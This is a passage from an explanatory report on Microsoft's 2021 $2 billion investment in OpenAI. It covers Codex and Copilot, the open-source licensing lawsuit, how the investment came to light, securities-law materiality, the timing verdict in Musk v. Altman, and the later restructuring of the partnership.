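Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 2 answers out of 200 are correct, the chance of success is 1 percent with one attempt but about 75 percent with 100. The single-attempt score is the better guide to what Copilot's early users got, since nobody wants to read through a hundred suggestions and most people asking for a function have not yet written the tests that would identify a correct one. Users could, however, also correct a suggestion that was nearly right.

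Codex did worse on longer instructions. When the researchers chained simple steps in one description, each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. These results are now outdated, since within about three years the best models were solving more than 90 percent of HumanEval.

No public document shows that Copilot depended on the 2021 agreement, though the timing suggests it may have. OpenAI had gathered the training data ten months before the deal closed, and Microsoft already held its GPT-3 license. The agreement's wider rights may have made Copilot easier to sell, or GitHub may already have had all the permission it needed.

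Microsoft was building other products on GPT-3. In May 2021 it announced that Power Apps, its tool for making simple business software, would get a feature that turned plain-English requests into formulas. That November it introduced the Azure OpenAI Service for business customers.

GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, at $10 a month or $100 a year, and kept it free for students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects. In January 2026 Nadella told investors that Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers, 75 percent more than a year earlier. Even if each paid only $100 a year, Copilot would bring in about $470 million annually.

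### The programmers' lawsuit

OpenAI trained Codex on other people's code, much of it under open-source licenses. These licenses typically let anyone copy the code if they keep the author's name and the license text with it. In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in California, arguing that Copilot reproduced licensed code without the name or the license text. They relied mainly on breach of the licenses and on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing an author's name and terms from a work. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

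GitHub and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Copilot generated new suggestions from what it had learned across all public code and that the programmers could not show that it had harmed them. Their argument was strongest on copying, because GitHub's research in 2021 had found that only about 0.1 percent of suggestions contained passages copied word for word from the training code. That is rare for any one user but adds up across millions of suggestions, and a programmer whose code Copilot reproduced would have had no easy way to find out.

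In June 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let the claim for breach of the open-source licenses continue. That September he paused the case so that the programmers could ask the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals whether the Act requires an identical copy. The answer matters for other language models too, since a model can reproduce the substance of a work while changing a few words or variable names.

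### The $100 million target

Copilot was Microsoft's product, and by 2022 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to earn revenue of its own. In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI "as we become a more commercial effort", according to the order in *Musk v. Altman*. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. In April Nadella, who was preparing to invest up to $10 billion more, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. Nadella later testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, as GeekWire reported.

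Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes from the time that the goal people at the company cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify the next investment. Murati testified that Altman also told her the target was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments". Her testimony is good evidence of what Altman told his staff, but only secondhand evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because he could have overstated Microsoft's wishes to motivate employees.

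Still, the $100 million target makes sense from Microsoft's side. It was 1 percent of the proposed investment, far too little to pay it back, but enough to show that customers would buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing staff and built up its business with large companies.

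## How the second investment became public

Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, of $2 billion, went unreported for about 22 months, until journalists looked into a third. In October 2022, The Information and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was seeking more money from Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) still mentioned only the $1 billion from three years earlier.

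### The reports of January 2023

On January 9, 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Semafor reported that Microsoft might invest $10 billion. The next morning, Mathews and Kahn (2023) confirmed the talks in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, but still counted only the $1 billion from 2019. They also reported that OpenAI had brought in about $35 million in 2022, roughly a third of the $100 million that, by Altman's account, Microsoft wanted to see before investing again. If that target was for 2022, OpenAI received the money despite missing it.

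A day later, on January 11, Fortune (2023) reported from documents it had seen that Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, "$2 billion more than has been publicly reported". The new deal would bring the total to $13 billion. Fortune also published the $92 billion maximum return, more than three years before lawyers questioned Nadella about it in court.

According to the documents, if OpenAI made a profit, a group called "first close partners" would recover its money first. Microsoft would then receive 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its own investment. If OpenAI earned $4 billion a year after repaying the first group, Microsoft would receive $3 billion a year and recover its $13 billion in a little over four years. But OpenAI expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022.

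In *Microsoft Bets Big on the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in *The New York Times* on January 12, Metz and Weise (2023) reported that Microsoft had "quietly invested another $2 billion" since 2019. They cited two unnamed people familiar with the investment, so the figure now had support from both documents and sources. They credited The Information and Fortune with reporting it earlier. Fortune evidently believed it was the first to publish the figure, but Metz and Weise did not say which of the two was first.

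Neither Fortune nor the *Times* said when Microsoft had invested the $2 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI gave the year on January 23, when they announced the new deal. Microsoft (2023) referred to "our previous investments in 2019 and 2021", and OpenAI (2023) used nearly the same words, but neither company gave an amount for 2021.

By then a careful reader could work out that the second investment was $2 billion, since Microsoft had invested twice before, the total was $3 billion, and the first investment was $1 billion. Redmond Channel Partner (2023), a trade publication for companies that sell Microsoft products, reported both the $2 billion and the year that same day, but larger outlets did not. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) gave the year without the amount, while *Microsoft adds $10 billion to investment in ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (Metz and Weise) gave the amount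 but spread it over "the next few years".

GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft had not announced the 2021 investment at the time and that PitchBook, a widely used database of private investments, had no record of it. It added that nobody appeared to have reported the investment before. Fortune had reported the money 12 days earlier, but nobody had reported that Microsoft invested it in 2021.

Microsoft's announcement also said that the new agreement "enables each of us to independently commercialize" the technology, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this was not new. Outsiders could not have known then that the line touched on the 2021 terms. Britain's competition regulator later traced OpenAI's right to commercialize to the 2021 contracts.

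### Why Microsoft could stay silent

When GeekWire pressed Microsoft on why it would not disclose the size of the 2023 investment, a spokesperson answered that the deal was not financially material. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies do not have to publish every material fact immediately, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to report certain events within four business days, including entering into a material contract outside the ordinary course of business.

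No fixed sum makes something material. Accountants often start from 5 percent of profit, but the SEC's staff have warned against relying on a percentage alone, because a smaller item can still be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

By size, the 2021 investment was well below that mark. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2021, Microsoft had revenue of $168.1 billion and a net profit of $61.3 billion:

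$2 billion ÷ $168.1 billion ≈ 1.2 percent of revenue

$2 billion ÷ $61.3 billion ≈ 3.3 percent of profit

Even the second percentage overstates the effect. Microsoft received a stake in exchange for the $2 billion, so it did not deduct the money from its profit as it would expenses like salaries or electricity. It would deduct only its share of OpenAI's losses, and OpenAI's entire expected loss for 2022 was less than 1 percent of Microsoft's annual profit.

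The argument was weaker in 2023. Ten billion dollars was about 14 percent of Microsoft's profit in its most recent full year, and GeekWire calculated that an acquisition of that size would have been the fourth largest in the company's history. Microsoft could reply that it would pay over several years, but investors were by then very interested in ChatGPT, and a reasonable investor might well have wanted to know the price.

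Microsoft was free to keep quiet about the 2021 investment because it was immaterial, but that does not explain why the company did so after announcing an investment half as large in 2019. Perhaps the partnership itself was the news in 2019, and a second payment seemed routine. Or the companies may have wanted to avoid more of the criticism that had followed the GPT-3 license six months earlier. The materiality rules protect investors in listed companies, so they did not require OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares, to tell its donors or the public.

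Microsoft later disclosed some of the figures in its own filings. In 2024 it reported a total commitment of $13 billion, and in its report for the quarter ending in September 2025 it said it had paid $11.6 billion so far. It did not divide that sum among the three investments, but Fortune's documents listed the first $3 billion as already contributed in January 2023, so Microsoft had probably paid all the 2021 money by then. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net profit for the September 2025 quarter by $3.1 billion, or about a tenth.

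### What the lawsuit added

Press reports and company announcements had established the amount and the year. The month and the return cap came from Musk's lawsuit. In her January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited an exhibit submitted by Musk's lawyers for the month, the cap and the amount. She cited a copy of the amended collaboration agreement from Microsoft's lawyers.

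The judge listed these terms among the facts that neither side disputed. That makes them more reliable than an allegation in a lawsuit, because Microsoft knew the real numbers and had good reason to correct a wrong one. But they are only a summary, and she let the parties keep parts of the record sealed, remarking that much of what they wanted to hide was irrelevant to the motions before her. She said she would reconsider if they used the same documents at trial.

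The same order narrowed the case against Microsoft to the claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to Musk. His claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract failed because he had dropped the contract claim on which it depended. His unjust enrichment claim failed because the judge found no evidence that Microsoft had received any benefit directly from him.

### The time limit

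The defendants argued that Musk had sued too late. California's statute of limitations for fraud gives a victim three years to sue after he discovers the fraud or has enough information that he should have. Musk sued in August 2024, so his fraud claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 2021. His unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI had a two-year limit, so its cutoff was August 2022.

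The second investment closed five months before the first of those cutoffs, but it did not become public until January 2023, after both had passed. Unless someone told Musk about it privately, he could not have known of it before either cutoff, so it could not have made his claims late.

This fit Musk's account. He argued that OpenAI had gradually become a commercial company, and that he could not have known how far the change had gone until 2023, when it announced the $10 billion deal. In March 2019 Altman had written to him that OpenAI LP's investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Musk called OpenAI's public statements "bare bones". In his view they hid how little the profit cap restrained anyone and how much of the nonprofit's staff and technology had moved to the for-profit side.

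OpenAI responded by citing Musk's testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". It also cited two drafts that Altman had emailed him, a term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither. The judge decided in January that the evidence supported both sides and left the question for trial.

The secrecy of the investment could give Musk only limited help, because the limitations period starts once a person knows enough to suspect that he has been misled, even if he does not know every detail. Musk had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. If he believed that, he already had a reason to investigate, and the companies' decision to keep a deal quiet six months later did not remove that reason.

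Microsoft made that post the center of its timing defense. Its lead trial lawyer, Russell Cohen, ended his closing argument by telling jurors to "just remember the tweet", his colleague Jay Jurata recalled in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Jurata had asked Nadella whether Musk ever contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 license or the 2023 investment. Nadella said no each time and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers, GeekWire reported.

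Jurata did not ask about the 2021 investment. The question would have backfired, since Musk could not have objected to an investment he had not heard of. It would also have reminded the jury that Microsoft and OpenAI had kept a $2 billion investment quiet during the period when, by their account, Musk should have been working out what was going on. Jurata may have avoided the question for these reasons, or he may simply have picked the three best-known events.

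### The verdict and the remaining claims

After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it that day and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with his claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of that trust.

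Because Musk lost on timing, the verdict did not settle whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had violated it, or whether Microsoft had known. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told Litigation Daily that the timing defense "largely overlapped" with the defense on the merits. Both relied on evidence that Musk had known for years that OpenAI would need billions from a for-profit business. She took the verdict to mean that the jury agreed with that evidence. The jury may well have believed it, but jurors did not have to decide that nobody had wronged Musk to find that he sued too late.

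Musk said he would appeal. By late May he had asked the judge to let him appeal before the rest of the case was over, and OpenAI had opposed the request. The rest of the case is mainly antitrust claims that the judge had set aside for a second phase, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and his company xAI for unfair competition and interference with its business.

Musk's antitrust claims could bring the 2021 investment back into court. Some rely on a section of the Clayton Act that restricts acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. A court applying it would have to ask what Microsoft obtained for its money, a question the jury never reached. In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider these claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They doubted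 the claims would get far, given the judge's skepticism.

ChatGPT users have also sued over the partnership, in a separate case from Musk's, arguing that Microsoft harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration.

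### What became of the terms

The terms of the 2021 investment no longer applied by the time the court published them. Semafor reported that in September 2024 Microsoft was still telling critics of the partnership that it owned no part of OpenAI and had only a right to capped profits. Within weeks the two companies had hired investment banks to help decide how much of OpenAI Microsoft should own. *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024) put Microsoft's total investment at about $13.75 billion. That matches the $13 billion from the first three deals plus the $750 million that Microsoft added in late 2024, according to the court order.

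The companies signed a nonbinding memorandum in September 2025 and completed the restructuring in October. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft gave up its capped returns for a roughly 27 percent stake, which it valued at about $135 billion. Nolan (2025) concluded that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

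On paper, the exchange favored Microsoft. Its combined cap had been $92 billion, or $104 billion after the first annual increase on the 2023 portion. The new stake was valued at $135 billion from the start and had no upper limit. But that value depended on what investors thought OpenAI was worth, while the caps limited the cash OpenAI might one day pay out.

The 2021 money no longer has terms of its own. If each dollar of the $13.75 billion earned an equal part of the stake, the $2 billion would account for:

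($2 billion ÷ $13.75 billion) × $135 billion ≈ $19.6 billion

That is nearly ten times the original investment, compared with a maximum of six times under the old cap.

In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, separate from its ownership stake. The Information reported that the new agreement capped those payments at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

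In May 2026 AP put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and said the company was moving toward one of the largest initial public offerings in history. To sell shares to the US public, OpenAI would have to file a prospectus describing its major shareholders and material contracts, including its agreements with Microsoft.
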